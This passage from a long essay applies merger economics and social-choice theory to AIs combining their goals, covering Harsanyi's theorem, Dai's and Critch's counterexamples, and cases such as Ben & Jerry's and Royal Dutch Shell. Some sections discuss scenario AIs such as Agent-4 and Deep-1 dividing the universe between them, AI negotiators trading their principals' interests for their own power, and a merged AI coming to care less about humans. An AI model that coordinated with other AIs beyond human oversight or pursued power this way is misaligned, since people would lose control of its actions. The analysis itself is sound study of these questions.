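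| Owner of the press | Printer would get, for $30,000 | Publisher would get, for $45,000 | Who invests | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | $45,000 | $40,000 | Printer | $20,000 |
| Publisher | $25,000 | $70,000 | Publisher | $35,000 |

The publisher should own the press, because her investment is worth more. But both investments together would produce a gain of $55,000, which neither form of ownership achieves. In this theory, a merger always gives one side control of the other's assets. This strengthens the new owner's incentive to invest and weakens the other side's, so whether a merger helps depends on whose investment matters more.

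Crémer reports an objection by the economist Michael Riordan, who thinks a merger is better defined by control of a company's internal management systems, including its accounts, than by ownership of its machines. A parent company that controls the accounts would manipulate them rather than pay a very large reward, so it cannot offer its managers strong incentives. Riordan's version is closer to the glassworks story, where the brewery's control of the accounts caused much of the damage.

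The theory applies most directly to AIs that merge into a joint organisation but keep their own goals, like Agent-4 and Deep-1 in the AI Futures Project scenario. Each would hesitate to invest in anything that only the other could keep if they fell out. If a successor replaces both parents, this problem disappears after the handover, because the parents no longer have anything to invest. It could still arise before the handover. If each AI's weight in the compromise depends on its strength, as in the values handshake, both have a reason to build up strength rather than do something more useful.

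### AI and central control

A buyer may also lack the knowledge to run the company it buys. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge, such as what a particular shop's customers like, is local and hard to put into words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses the property-rights theory to examine whether this will still be true if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do.

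Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom runs one asset. It could describe a café chain with two cafés. Under centralised ownership, headquarters owns both cafés. Under decentralised ownership, each manager owns their own. The choice depends on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) measures the benefit of coordination. It is the factor by which a little more investment becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. It is at least 1.
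- α (alpha) measures how well a manager can do alone. It is the share of an investment's value that she could still get from her own café without headquarters, from 0 to 1.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that centralised ownership is more efficient if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, for example, λ has to be above 1.6.

The formula comes from how the parties divide their income. Each gets the average of what they would add across every order in which the three could join the business. A manager joins last in a third of these orders, and what she adds then doesn't depend on who owns the cafés. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining half, she joins before headquarters and is on her own.

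Suppose some extra effort by a manager would be worth $6,000 to her and headquarters when they have only her café. If she owns it, she gets a sixth of the $6,000, or $1,000, from the orders in which she joins second, after headquarters. She also gets half of α × $6,000 from the orders in which she is on her own, which is $600 if α is 0.2. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets nothing on her own, but the $1,000 becomes λ × $1,000. Her incentive is therefore stronger under centralised ownership if λ is above 1.6. Owning both cafés never weakens headquarters' own incentive, so centralisation can be better even when λ is below 1.6.

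The result reverses if only a café's manager can have the local knowledge and the café is worthless without it. Owning the cafés then gives headquarters no bargaining advantage, because it can't run either one without its manager, but the managers still lose what they could have earned alone. So joint income is higher if the managers own the cafés, however large λ is. If AI can learn from sales records what the managers know and pass it on to headquarters, the original condition applies again.

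AI might also let headquarters handle more information. With ten identical managers and α at 0.2, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula requires λ above about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of five cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten.

Their model still leaves several reasons to decentralise. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions for itself. Machines can't foresee everything, so separate AIs may need the right to act when something unexpected happens. Local decisions may be better in turbulent times. Laws may also limit mergers or require a human to decide, and people may prefer a human judge or coach.

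Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say early evidence mostly supports their prediction. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart used a satellite network to manage the stock of every store from its head office. But Crémer says better information technology has also let companies buy more from outsiders than ever before. Richard Langlois notes that Intel and Microsoft were far less vertically integrated than the big companies of earlier times. The two trends can coexist, since a company can take decisions away from its shop managers while buying more of its supplies from others.

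The café model is also of little use for understanding AIs with a shared goal. In the model, ownership matters because it gives people a reason to invest. If headquarters and the managers were copies of one AI that all wanted the same thing, none of them would need ownership as a reason to invest, and it would hardly matter who owned the cafés.

### One AI in charge of everything

Wei Dai described what companies of this kind might do in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), eleven years after he first compared merging with trade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's. Dai's argument requires only that a company's workers are AIs that all try to do what its chief executive wants. The AIs don't have to merge their utility functions, or even have any.

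Many industries favour large companies, for example because they can spread fixed costs over more sales. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging. Suppose a steel monopoly charges $100 for a tonne that costs $60 to make, and a car monopoly could use another tonne to earn $80. The sale doesn't happen, although it would create $20 of value. If the two merged, the car division could get the steel at its $60 cost. Dai thinks companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. He attributes most of this cost to differences in values, and thinks a company of AIs would avoid nearly all of it. On efficiency grounds alone, he sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything. Countries that placed their whole economies under one AI might then outcompete those that refused.

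Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for a newsletter on AI alignment, found the argument compelling but raised several objections in the comments. In his experience of large companies, the problem was a plan too large and complicated for him to understand, rather than his own goals. Even perfectly loyal AIs might need a lot of effort to explain such a plan to each other.

Dai replied that they wouldn't have to. A company with fully loyal workers could run each division like a separate business, with a chief executive who looked for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This "divisions" model, which Dai took from the economist Robin Hanson, is essentially selective intervention. Williamson's reasons for thinking that selective intervention fails all involve people with conflicting interests, such as the manager who ruins the furnaces or the brewery that manipulates the accounts.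 Dai's reply would be a good one if everyone shared one goal.

Shah also worried that divisions of one giant company would no longer compete with other firms, so nobody could learn from which ones survived. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and the company could close those that lost money, though he admitted it might be hard to judge how much a loss-making division helped the others. Shah replied that if a division were the only supplier of its product, the company would have nothing to replace it with, but he guessed this effect was small.

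They disagreed more about whether anyone would allow such a company to exist. Shah expected existing laws to stop companies from becoming too powerful and was more concerned about governments. Dai thought monopolies in different industries might be free to merge, and that competition between countries would pressure those that kept their economies divided.

By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest cost companies much more than other problems do. Dai was still a little unsure, because Hanson had said that people with perfectly matched values could still coordinate badly. Dai asked him what the other causes were but got no answer. Weber and Camerer's experiment provides one, the lack of a shared shorthand, which slowed their students down after a merger even though nobody gained from the delay. Copies of a single AI might avoid that problem because they would start with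 the same shorthand, but two AIs built separately might not.

### Cheaper contracts

Dai's argument covers only how AI would change the cost of running a company, but AI could also make contracts cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, consider AI agents that shop, negotiate and sign agreements on someone's behalf. Such agents may do the work behind transaction costs very cheaply, including checking that the other side keeps to a contract. An agent can collect quotes from many suppliers at once and keep bargaining for months, because its time costs so little. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to change which things companies make themselves and which they buy.

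Markets full of AI agents would also have new problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers may get so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Sellers may deliberately make their prices hard for agents to compare. Shahidi and colleagues therefore consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. They also don't analyze superintelligence, so their conclusions apply more to an ordinary company choosing a supplier than to two AIs dividing the universe.

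Coase pointed out in 1937 that an invention can reduce both the cost of running a business and the cost of buying from one. The telephone, for example, made it easier to manage a distant factory but also easier to buy from one. He concluded that an invention makes companies larger if it reduces the cost of managing more than the cost of buying, and smaller if it does the reverse. In the original brewery example, the contract cost $500,000 a year and the merger $350,000. If AI cut the contract's cost to $100,000 and the merger's to $150,000, the brewery should sell the glassworks, but if it cut them to $200,000 and $50,000, the brewery should keep it.

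Whether AIs with different goals should merge or contract with each other depends largely on what they can verify about each other. If Dai was right that a new machine is easier to check than an existing one, AI would make merging easier to a greater extent than contracting. But if AIs could inspect each other while running as reliably as they could check a new machine, they could trust each other's promises and trade while keeping their own goals.

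## What happens when the merging organisations want different things?

Nearly all the companies in the merger studies are trying to make money, even when they disagree with each other over prices. When two of them merge, they combine factories, staff and debts, but their shareholders want the same thing from the new company as they wanted from the old ones. Value merging begins with agents that want different things and has to combine their goals. Most company mergers never attempt this, which is the biggest gap in the comparison.

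A high failure rate among ordinary mergers is therefore weak evidence about whether compromises between goals work, and so are the mergers that succeed.

### Why shareholders can agree on profit

A company's shareholders can share a goal even though they often have little in common. Suppose two people each own half of a bakery. One gives her spare money to an animal shelter, and the other spends his on a boat. If the bakery's yearly profit rises from $100,000 to $120,000, each has another $10,000 to spend. So they agree that the bakery should make as much money as possible, though neither cares how the other spends the money.

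In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) set out when this agreement would be unanimous. The company must be too small to affect prices, and people must be able to buy and sell everything they care about, including protection against every risk. The company must also not cause externalities, which are harms or benefits to outsiders that nobody pays for. Under these conditions, a more valuable company makes its shareholders richer and nobody else worse off, so even shareholders who care about other people will want it to maximise its value.

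The bakery earns money and each owner spends a share of it on what they want, so the owners don't have to merge their values. Similarly, an AI that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make thumbtacks could run a mine together and divide the metal, and neither would have to care about the other's product. The three AIs that divide up space in the AI Futures Project scenario do roughly this. A shared goal matters more when the AIs care about something they can't divide, such as whether a particular forest survives.

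### When shareholders disagree

Real companies don't meet all of these conditions. A shareholder who buys a lot of the company's product may want lower prices, and one who works there may want higher wages. Hart and Zingales think these conflicts are mostly minor. They know of no case where shareholders pushed a company to cut prices because they were also customers, though workers whose pensions are invested in shares have pressed companies to treat staff better.

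They take externalities much more seriously. The economist Milton Friedman argued that even shareholders who care about the environment should want their company to maximise profit. If the company gives money to an environmental charity, all the shareholders pay, whereas if it distributes the money to them, those who care can donate their own share.

This works for donations, but not when the company's business itself causes the harm. DuPont's factories produce large amounts of plastic waste, which would be very expensive for shareholders to clean up with their dividends. In 2021, 81% of DuPont's shareholders voted to make the company disclose how much plastic it releases. Another of Hart and Zingales's examples is Danco, a company that distributes an abortion pill in the United States. An investor who opposes abortion can't undo the company's sales by giving money away. Another investor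 may think the sales do good, so whatever Danco does, one of them will be paying for the other's values.

Hart and Zingales gave a numerical example in an earlier article, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). A company can make $150 while its pollution does $60 of harm to other people, or make $100 without polluting. Polluting therefore adds $50 to profit. A shareholder gives other people's losses a weight of λ, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means treating them like her own. She will vote for the clean option when 60λ is greater than 50, or when λ is above about 0.83.

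A vote like this can produce a different outcome from a weighted compromise. Suppose the owners of 51% of the shares have a λ of 0.8 and the rest have a λ of 1. The majority will vote to pollute, but a company that used the average λ of about 0.9 would choose the clean option.

Even a company whose shareholders would vote for the clean option may not stay clean. A buyer who cares only about money can offer $120 for it and threaten to force out anyone who refuses, paying them only $110. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the result, so they take the $120. The buyer then pollutes and makes $150. Buying a dirty company to reform it offers no similar profit, because the buyer would have to pay $150 for a business that would then make only $100.

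Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They say it may be weaker than it used to be, since American companies can now effectively force a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote. But it may be one reason why so few companies in the merger record have goals other than profit.

They also concede that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, maximising market value might be the best available goal. Profit would then be more a way to avoid arguing about values than a value everyone holds.

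### Companies with different kinds of owner

Aiming for profit doesn't resolve every disagreement among owners who also work for the company, supply it or buy from it. Suppose ten farmers own a cooperative that sells their crops. Six grow wheat and four grow cranberries. A grain dryer would bring each wheat grower $1,000 and cost each cranberry grower $2,000. The wheat growers win the vote six to four, and the farmers as a group lose $2,000.

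In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the law professor Henry Hansmann (2006) describes two costs of shared ownership. One is bad decisions like this, and the other is the time and effort that owners spend informing themselves, arguing and forming alliances. Both costs tend to rise as the owners' interests diverge.

Hansmann thinks the pattern of ownership shows that these costs are large. In firms with two or three owners, the owners often have different interests, as when one provides the money and another runs the business, and they can settle their differences by negotiation. In firms with more owners, the owners nearly always have similar interests. Farmers' cooperatives typically handle one crop, although handling several would spread their risk. When employees own a firm, they usually all do much the same job, such as driving its buses or practising law. Some leading law firms used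 to divide their profits strictly by age, which removed any financial reward for working harder but left the partners with less to fight about.

Owners may also find it hard to discipline each other. Local hardware shops have often jointly owned the company whose brand they use, but this is rare in fast food. Hansmann suggests this is because a fast-food chain has to punish restaurants that fall below its standards, sometimes by expelling them, and co-owners who expect equal treatment can't do this rigorously. Two AIs that formed a joint organisation and kept their own goals might have the same difficulty, which would give them a reason to build a separate arbiter.

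Hansmann admits that he is relying on casual observation. He knows of no systematic evidence on how quickly mixed ownership becomes rarer as the number of owners grows, and he can't tell whether the arguing or the bad decisions do more harm. The second question matters a good deal for AIs, because they might argue with very little time or effort and still make bad decisions.

Part of the pattern also has a rival explanation. Worker-controlled firms account for less than 1% of employment in most of North America and Western Europe. In an earlier essay, *Employee Ownership Of Firms* (1998), Hansmann argued that employee ownership is relatively efficient in many circumstances, but only if the employees in control have very similar interests. Skillman and Dow (2005), in *Collective Choice and Control Rights in Firms*, reply that workers could in principle trade shares in their firms as investors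 do, and that if the market for those shares were competitive enough, workers would agree on maximising value for the same reasons investors do.

Skillman and Dow think the real difference between investors and workers is that money moves between companies more easily than people do. An investor who dislikes a company's plans can sell the shares within minutes, but a worker may have to move house to change jobs. Workers therefore have more reason to disagree about what their firm does. In their model, investors can also take over a worker-controlled firm more easily than workers can take over an investor-controlled one. Worker-controlled firms could therefore be rare even if their members had no trouble making decisions. This is a serious objection to Hansmann's account of worker ownership, but it doesn't obviously explain why wheat and cranberry growers form separate cooperatives.

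Two merging AIs would be like the two partners Hansmann describes, who often manage to negotiate. A merger of five or six AIs might be much harder. But the owners Hansmann describes keep their own interests and have to settle new disputes every year, while AIs that built a successor would have to agree only once.

### Ben & Jerry's

Only a few well-known deals resemble a written compromise between companies with different goals or separate owners. They are well known because they lasted unusually long or ended in a public quarrel, so they can't show how often such compromises work.

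The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a social mission as well as a commercial one when the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million. The sale agreement created a board, independent of Unilever, to protect the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever would be responsible for finance and operations.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Its board saw this as a question of human rights and so part of the social mission. But where a company sells its products is also an operational decision, and this one was expensive for Unilever because several American states moved to sell their investments in the company. In 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli side of the business to the local licensee, which would keep selling the ice cream in both Israel and the occupied West Bank.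 Unilever said its responsibility for finance and operations gave it the right to do so.

Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale. A judge refused to block it while the case went on, and the two sides settled in December 2022. In November 2024, Ben & Jerry's sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping it from publicly supporting Palestinian refugees. It later added a claim that Unilever had removed its chief executive because of his commitment to the social mission. Unilever rejected the accusations. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost the independence the agreement was supposed to guarantee.

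That December, Unilever turned its ice-cream business into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Ben & Jerry's therefore began 2026 under a parent that had not negotiated the original agreement, and the two were already disputing who could sit on the independent board.

The agreement gave each side a list of subjects to decide, rather than giving each goal a weight, and this worked well enough to keep them out of court for 22 years. Like all complex contracts, it had gaps, and the sales decision exposed one because it belonged on both lists. A compromise utility function wouldn't have this gap, since it gives a number to every outcome. But the AIs that wrote it would still have to foresee what it would recommend in situations they had never considered. If they disliked the result after handing everything over to a successor, they couldn't go to court as Ben & Jerry's could.

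The case is weaker evidence that people with different values can't run a business together, because Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and controlled its money, so the two sides were never equal. Hart and Zingales doubt that founders can protect a social mission by writing it into a company's charter, because it is hard to specify in advance what the mission requires and courts are reluctant to overrule a board's business judgement. An independent board with the power to sue protects a mission better than a mission statement does, though it did not give Ben & Jerry's the final say over where its ice cream was sold.

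### Royal Dutch and Shell

The contract between the oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell lasted much longer. In 1907, they combined their operations and agreed to split the proceeds, 60% to Royal Dutch and 40% to Shell. They remained two parent companies, one Dutch and one British, each with its own board and shareholders. The arrangement survived two world wars and the nationalisation of oilfields in several countries.

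Royal Dutch and Shell's 60:40 split happens to match the ratio in Scott Alexander's example of a values handshake, but the two agreements work differently. If a new oilfield made $100 million, Royal Dutch's shareholders got $60 million and Shell's got $40 million. Both groups wanted money, so both wanted the total to be larger. In Alexander's example, the paperclip maker gains nothing from its partner's thumbtacks.

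The fixed ratio also removed most reasons to renegotiate. If each parent had kept its own oilfields and contributed the profits, the one with the better fields would eventually have asked for a larger share. Once they had pooled the fields, neither could easily tell which profits it had earned. AIs that wanted to keep a bargain over resources might likewise benefit from pooling them and fixing each party's share.

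In 2004, the group admitted that it had greatly overstated its oil reserves, and critics complained that having two parent companies made it hard to tell who was in charge. After the scandal, the parents unified under a single new company in 2005. Royal Dutch's shareholders received 60% of it and Shell's received 40%, the same split as in the original contract.

This is impressive, but it is evidence about sharing money rather than combining goals. It is also a single case that people remember because it lasted 98 years, and a profit-sharing contract that collapsed after three years would be much less well known.

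### Mergers of equals

Companies that want the same thing can still disagree about who should be in charge. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes control and pays a premium over the target's market value. In a "merger of equals", two companies of similar size negotiate a friendly deal that gives each about half the seats on the new board. Knowledge at Wharton's *CEOs Serve Themselves First in Mergers of Equals* gives several examples, including Daimler-Benz and Chrysler.

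Supporters of these deals say that keeping directors and senior managers from both companies creates more value for everyone. *Do CEOs in Mergers Trade Power for Premium?* (Wulf, 2004) examined whether the chief executives had another motive. In an early draft, *Do CEOs of Target Firms Trade Power for Premium?* (2000), Wulf found that the buyer's shareholders captured more of the gains on average. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the target's shareholders also did worse when the agreement gave the target's directors a larger share of the new board and included a succession plan for the chief executive or chairman.

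Wulf's explanation is that the target's chief executive accepts a lower price in return for power in the merged company. Suppose a buyer would pay $13 billion for a company worth $10 billion, but the target's chief executive agrees to $11 billion and a promise of the top job in two years. The shareholders then receive $2 billion less than the buyer would have paid.

The returns alone don't prove a trade of this kind, because a company with a weak bargaining position might get a low price and ask for board seats as consolation. But the pattern fits the theory and suggests that the terms of a compromise can depend on what the negotiators want for themselves. The same could happen if AIs negotiated a merger on behalf of people, as they do in *AI 2027*.

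In July 2013, the advertising companies Omnicom and Publicis announced a merger of equals that would have created the largest advertising group in the world. Their chief executives planned to run it together at first, but the companies called off the merger in May 2014, before it took effect. Tax and regulatory issues had delayed the deal, and the companies couldn't agree on who should get some of the senior posts, including finance director.

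Both companies sold advertising services for profit, so their goals didn't deeply conflict. They could have divided the new company's shares exactly, but they couldn't split the finance director's job. Mergers that fall through like this are missing from most studies of how merged companies perform. If the pairs that find it hardest to share control tend to give up before signing, those studies will make sharing control look easier than it is.

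### What employees think the company is for

Many employees want their work to have some point other than making a profit for shareholders. *Corporate Purpose and Acquisitions* (Gartenberg and Yiu, 2021) defines a company's purpose as a set of beliefs about the meaning of its work beyond its financial results. Gartenberg and Yiu measured purpose by surveying employees about how meaningful they found their work.

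Employees' sense of purpose was 10% lower in companies that had recently made an acquisition than in companies that had not, after adjusting for differences in purpose and performance before the deal. The drop was larger when the buyer gave only a vague public reason for the acquisition, or when companies in the buyer's industry rarely bought companies in the target's. But about 35% of acquisitions were followed by a stronger sense of purpose, and these deals tended to perform better. The published version of the study, *Acquisitions and Corporate Purpose*, covers 831 deals and about 1.7 million employees, and also finds that purpose falls on average.

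Employees who joined a company for one aim may find it hard to care about another. One of the researchers saw a possible case of this first-hand, as a senior employee of a technology company that prided itself on service and bought a design agency that prided itself on creativity. A profitable merger can therefore still involve a conflict of values, though shareholders might not notice it.

Gartenberg and Yiu warn that their results are only correlations, since a company's struggles may both discourage its staff and lead it to make acquisitions. The survey also measures how strongly employees believe in their work, not what they believe it is for. Their sense of purpose might fall because the companies' aims conflict, nobody has explained the deal, or they fear losing their jobs.

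## Can two agents always agree on a compromise utility function?

Mathematics is the best guide to whether two agents can agree on a compromise between their goals, because company mergers offer few real examples of one. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1950s, mostly with a society and its citizens in mind. Assuming that both agents have utility functions, the results are encouraging if the agents also hold the same beliefs about the world. If their beliefs differ, an agent with one set of beliefs and one set of goals may not be able to carry out the deal they both want.

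### When both agents believe the same things

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved what Mongin (1994) calls one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions. Applied to two AIs, A and B, that merge into one, they are:

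- A and B each maximise expected utility.
- The merged AI also maximises expected utility.
- The merged AI respects unanimity. If both parents think one option at least as good as another, so does the merged AI, and if one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the merged AI.

The options can be gambles, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem is that the merged AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its parents' functions:

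U(x) = a × A(x) + b × B(x)

Here A(x) and B(x) are the parents' utilities for an outcome x, and a and b are positive weights. Adding a constant to the sum would not change any choice.

The theorem rules out many compromises that look reasonable. Suppose A wants trees, B wants wells, and they jointly own a field whose soil is equally likely to be clay or sand. The field has room for 30 trees or 10 wells if the soil is clay, and 10 trees or 30 wells if it is sand. If they divide the field in half, A gets 15 trees on clay or 5 on sand, an average of 10, and B also averages 10 wells.

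A merged AI that puts equal weight on trees and wells will test the soil, then use the whole field for trees if it finds clay and for wells if it finds sand. A now has an even chance of 30 trees, which is worth 15 trees to it, and B has an even chance of 30 wells. Both prefer this to dividing the field.

If the parents worry that one of them will end up with nothing, they might tell the merged AI to multiply the number of trees by the number of wells instead. On clay, 30 trees and no wells would score 0, while 15 trees and 5 wells would score 75. The merged AI would divide the field on either soil, so each parent would expect 10 instead of 15. According to Harsanyi's theorem, any utility function other than a weighted sum will sometimes go against the parents' shared wishes like this.

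However, the weights mean nothing until the parents fix their units. If A gave each tree ten points instead of one, its preferences would be the same, but a merged AI with "equal" weights would plant trees on any soil. Harsanyi meant his theorem to defend utilitarianism, and Greaves discusses the objection that the utility numbers may not measure anyone's well-being. Merging AIs don't have that problem, since they only need the numbers to describe their preferences.

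### Paperclips or staples

Even when two AIs agree on all the facts, a weighted sum can lead to a merger that one of them would refuse. In the first of his two counterexamples, Dai imagined one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets one point if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and nothing otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a destructive war or convert half the universe each.

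Suppose they build a successor that adds up their points, and it could have either an 81% chance of reaching the paperclip goal or an 80% chance of reaching the staple goal. It will ignore staples, because 0.81 is more than 0.80. The staple AI can predict this, so it won't agree to the merger. Dai thought each AI should insist on close to a 50% chance of reaching its goal. This presumably applies to evenly matched AIs, since one that would probably lose a war should settle for less.

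The successor could choose between the goals at random, but it has no reason to. By its own utility function, a coin toss is worth ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.805, which is less than the 0.81 it gets from making paperclips. In standard decision theory, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, so a gamble is never better than the best of them.

As Greaves notes, the economist Peter Diamond questioned this requirement in 1967 for judgements about what is best overall. If two people want a prize that they can't share, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them. But a planner who follows the standard theory can't rank the toss above both giving the prize to the first person and giving it to the second.

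Dai's example doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem. If the parents set the weight on paperclips at about 0.497 and the weight on staples at 0.503, the two goals score the same, so the successor is indifferent between paperclips, staples and a coin toss. But it could still make paperclips every time without going against its goal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes the same difficulty in general terms. The weights may leave the successor with several equally good policies, only one of which its parents agreed on. Critch suggests adjusting the parents' utility functions very slightly so that the agreed policy scores highest.

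### Tossing the coin first

A simpler reply to Dai is that the AIs can toss the coin before they build the successor. Both give up control of their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. The successor is then an ordinary maximiser, and each AI had an even chance of having its goal chosen. If one AI is stronger, they can use a coin biased in its favour.

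This solves the problem of the paperclips and staples, provided that the loser can't back out. Dai later gave an example in which it can. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if A loses the roll and nothing binds it to the result, it will go to war anyway, and B's chance of being conquered rises from 90% to 99%. The AIs therefore have to hand over control before the toss, and they have to trust that handover as much as in any other merger.

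Tossing a coin is also wasteful if the two goals are partly compatible. In the first section's example of two plots of land, the winner of a coin toss would fill both plots with a total of 40 trees or 40 wells, so each parent would expect 20 of the thing it wants. The successor with a weighted sum produced 30 of each.

### The safe

Dai's second counterexample depends on different beliefs rather than conflicting goals. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 points and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different prior beliefs.

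| | Confidence in each guess it considers | Expected value of trying it | Value of keeping the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI on its own | 90% | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 2 |
| Merged AI with averaged beliefs | 45% | 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 | 2 |

On their own, both AIs try their guesses. The merged AI tries neither, so both parents would refuse to merge.

A coin toss doesn't help here. If a second dollar is also worth 2 points, the winner would spend one dollar on its own guess and the other on something else, for a total of 4.7 points. An even chance of 4.7 is worth 2.35, which is less than the 2.7 each AI expects if they stay separate.

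Two intelligent AIs might still disagree after talking, because evidence and argument may not remove a difference in priors. The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and according to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), one of its central ideas is that rational agents may reasonably hold different beliefs. Still, an AI that learns that an equally capable one is 90% sure of a different combination has some reason to doubt its own, and if its confidence fell below two-thirds, it would keep its dollar.

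### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The merged AI has a good reason to leave the safe alone. At most one of the guesses is right, so trying both means paying $2 to open one safe. On the averaged beliefs, there is a 90% chance that one of the guesses works, which is worth 2.7 points, but the $2 is worth 4 points elsewhere. The parents both want to spend the money only because each is confident that the other is wrong.

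In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious if people want the same thing for different reasons. He argues that a society has no duty to respect such unanimity, even if everyone involved is perfectly rational.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and being killed at −5. A man who is 85% sure he will win expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, so he would rather fight. If both are that confident, both want the duel, though they can't both be right. Anyone who thought them evenly matched would expect the duel to be worth −2 to each man.

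This problem affects every way of combining beliefs and values separately. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that combine their members' beliefs into one set and their members' values into another, then maximise expected utility. They required the group to accept any belief that all its members share and to make Pareto-optimal decisions, meaning that no other decision would be better for one member without being worse for another. They proved that the group can meet these requirements only by taking its beliefs from a single member, whom economists call a dictator.

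*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion about combining whole sets of preferences. If the group only has to respect strict preferences that all its members share, it has to copy one member's preferences. If it also has to respect the preferences of some members whenever the others are indifferent, no rule works. Both results need some technical assumptions, and Mongin notes elsewhere that the stricter requirement causes no contradiction if the members have identical beliefs or identical utilities.

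Some economists have responded by weakening the unanimity requirement. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect a shared preference only if its members agree on all the probabilities involved. They prove that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs. This is very close to Dai's original proposal for a merged AI, which combined the parents' prior beliefs as well as their utility functions.

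Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to learn from evidence in the standard way. He finds that the group must then combine beliefs by a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. This wouldn't open the safe either, because if each AI gave the other's guess a 1% chance, the merged AI would be only about 34% confident in each guess.

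A government can sensibly ignore spurious unanimity, since it shouldn't have to approve of duels just because both duellists are overconfident. But two AIs considering a merger each judge it by their own beliefs, and either can refuse. An AI that is sure of its combination won't hand its dollar to a successor that doubts the combination, even if an impartial observer would share those doubts.

### More weight for the better forecaster

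Critch instead insisted on a policy that is Pareto-optimal by the parties' own beliefs, and gave up the idea that the merged agent should have a single set of beliefs. He later published a revised version of the result with Stuart Russell.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer betting on the colour to an even split.

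A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Suppose it puts weight *w* on Alice's utility and 1 − *w* on Bob's. When the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*w*, while halving it scores 20 whatever the weights are. If *w* is above two-thirds, the robot gives Alice the whole cake whether it is red or green. If *w* is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always halves it.

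Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal robot has to do two things. It judges how good an action is for each person by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that they gave to what the robot has since observed:

Alice's weight : Bob's weight = *w* × P(Alice) : (1 − *w*) × P(Bob)

If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Alice now has 90% of the weight, more than the two-thirds she needs to get the whole cake. If they had been only 60% sure of their colours, a red cake would have given her 60% of the weight, and the robot would have cut it in half. The robot therefore settles only those bets that both owners would want.

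When the parties have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every observation, so the weights never change. Harsanyi's formula is therefore a special case of the theorem, as *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) points out.

With the same method, the two AIs would agree to merge before they tried the safe. Their successor would judge each AI's guess by that AI's own beliefs, so it would try both combinations and use the contents for the AI whose guess was right. Each AI would expect 2.7 points, just as it does on its own.

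Companies use a similar device, called an earn-out, when the seller is more optimistic than the buyer. The buyer pays less upfront, then pays more later if the business does as well as the seller predicted. An earn-out transfers only money, whereas Critch's policy changes how much weight the merged agent gives each party's goals.

That change can become very large. If one parent gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance, the other gives each a 50% chance, and all ten happen, the first parent's share of the weight rises from 50% to about 86%. A parent that gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight. If one of two merging AIs cared about humans and the other was better at forecasting, the merged AI would probably care less about humans over time. The AI that cared about them might accept these terms anyway, because it would expect its own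 forecasts to be better.

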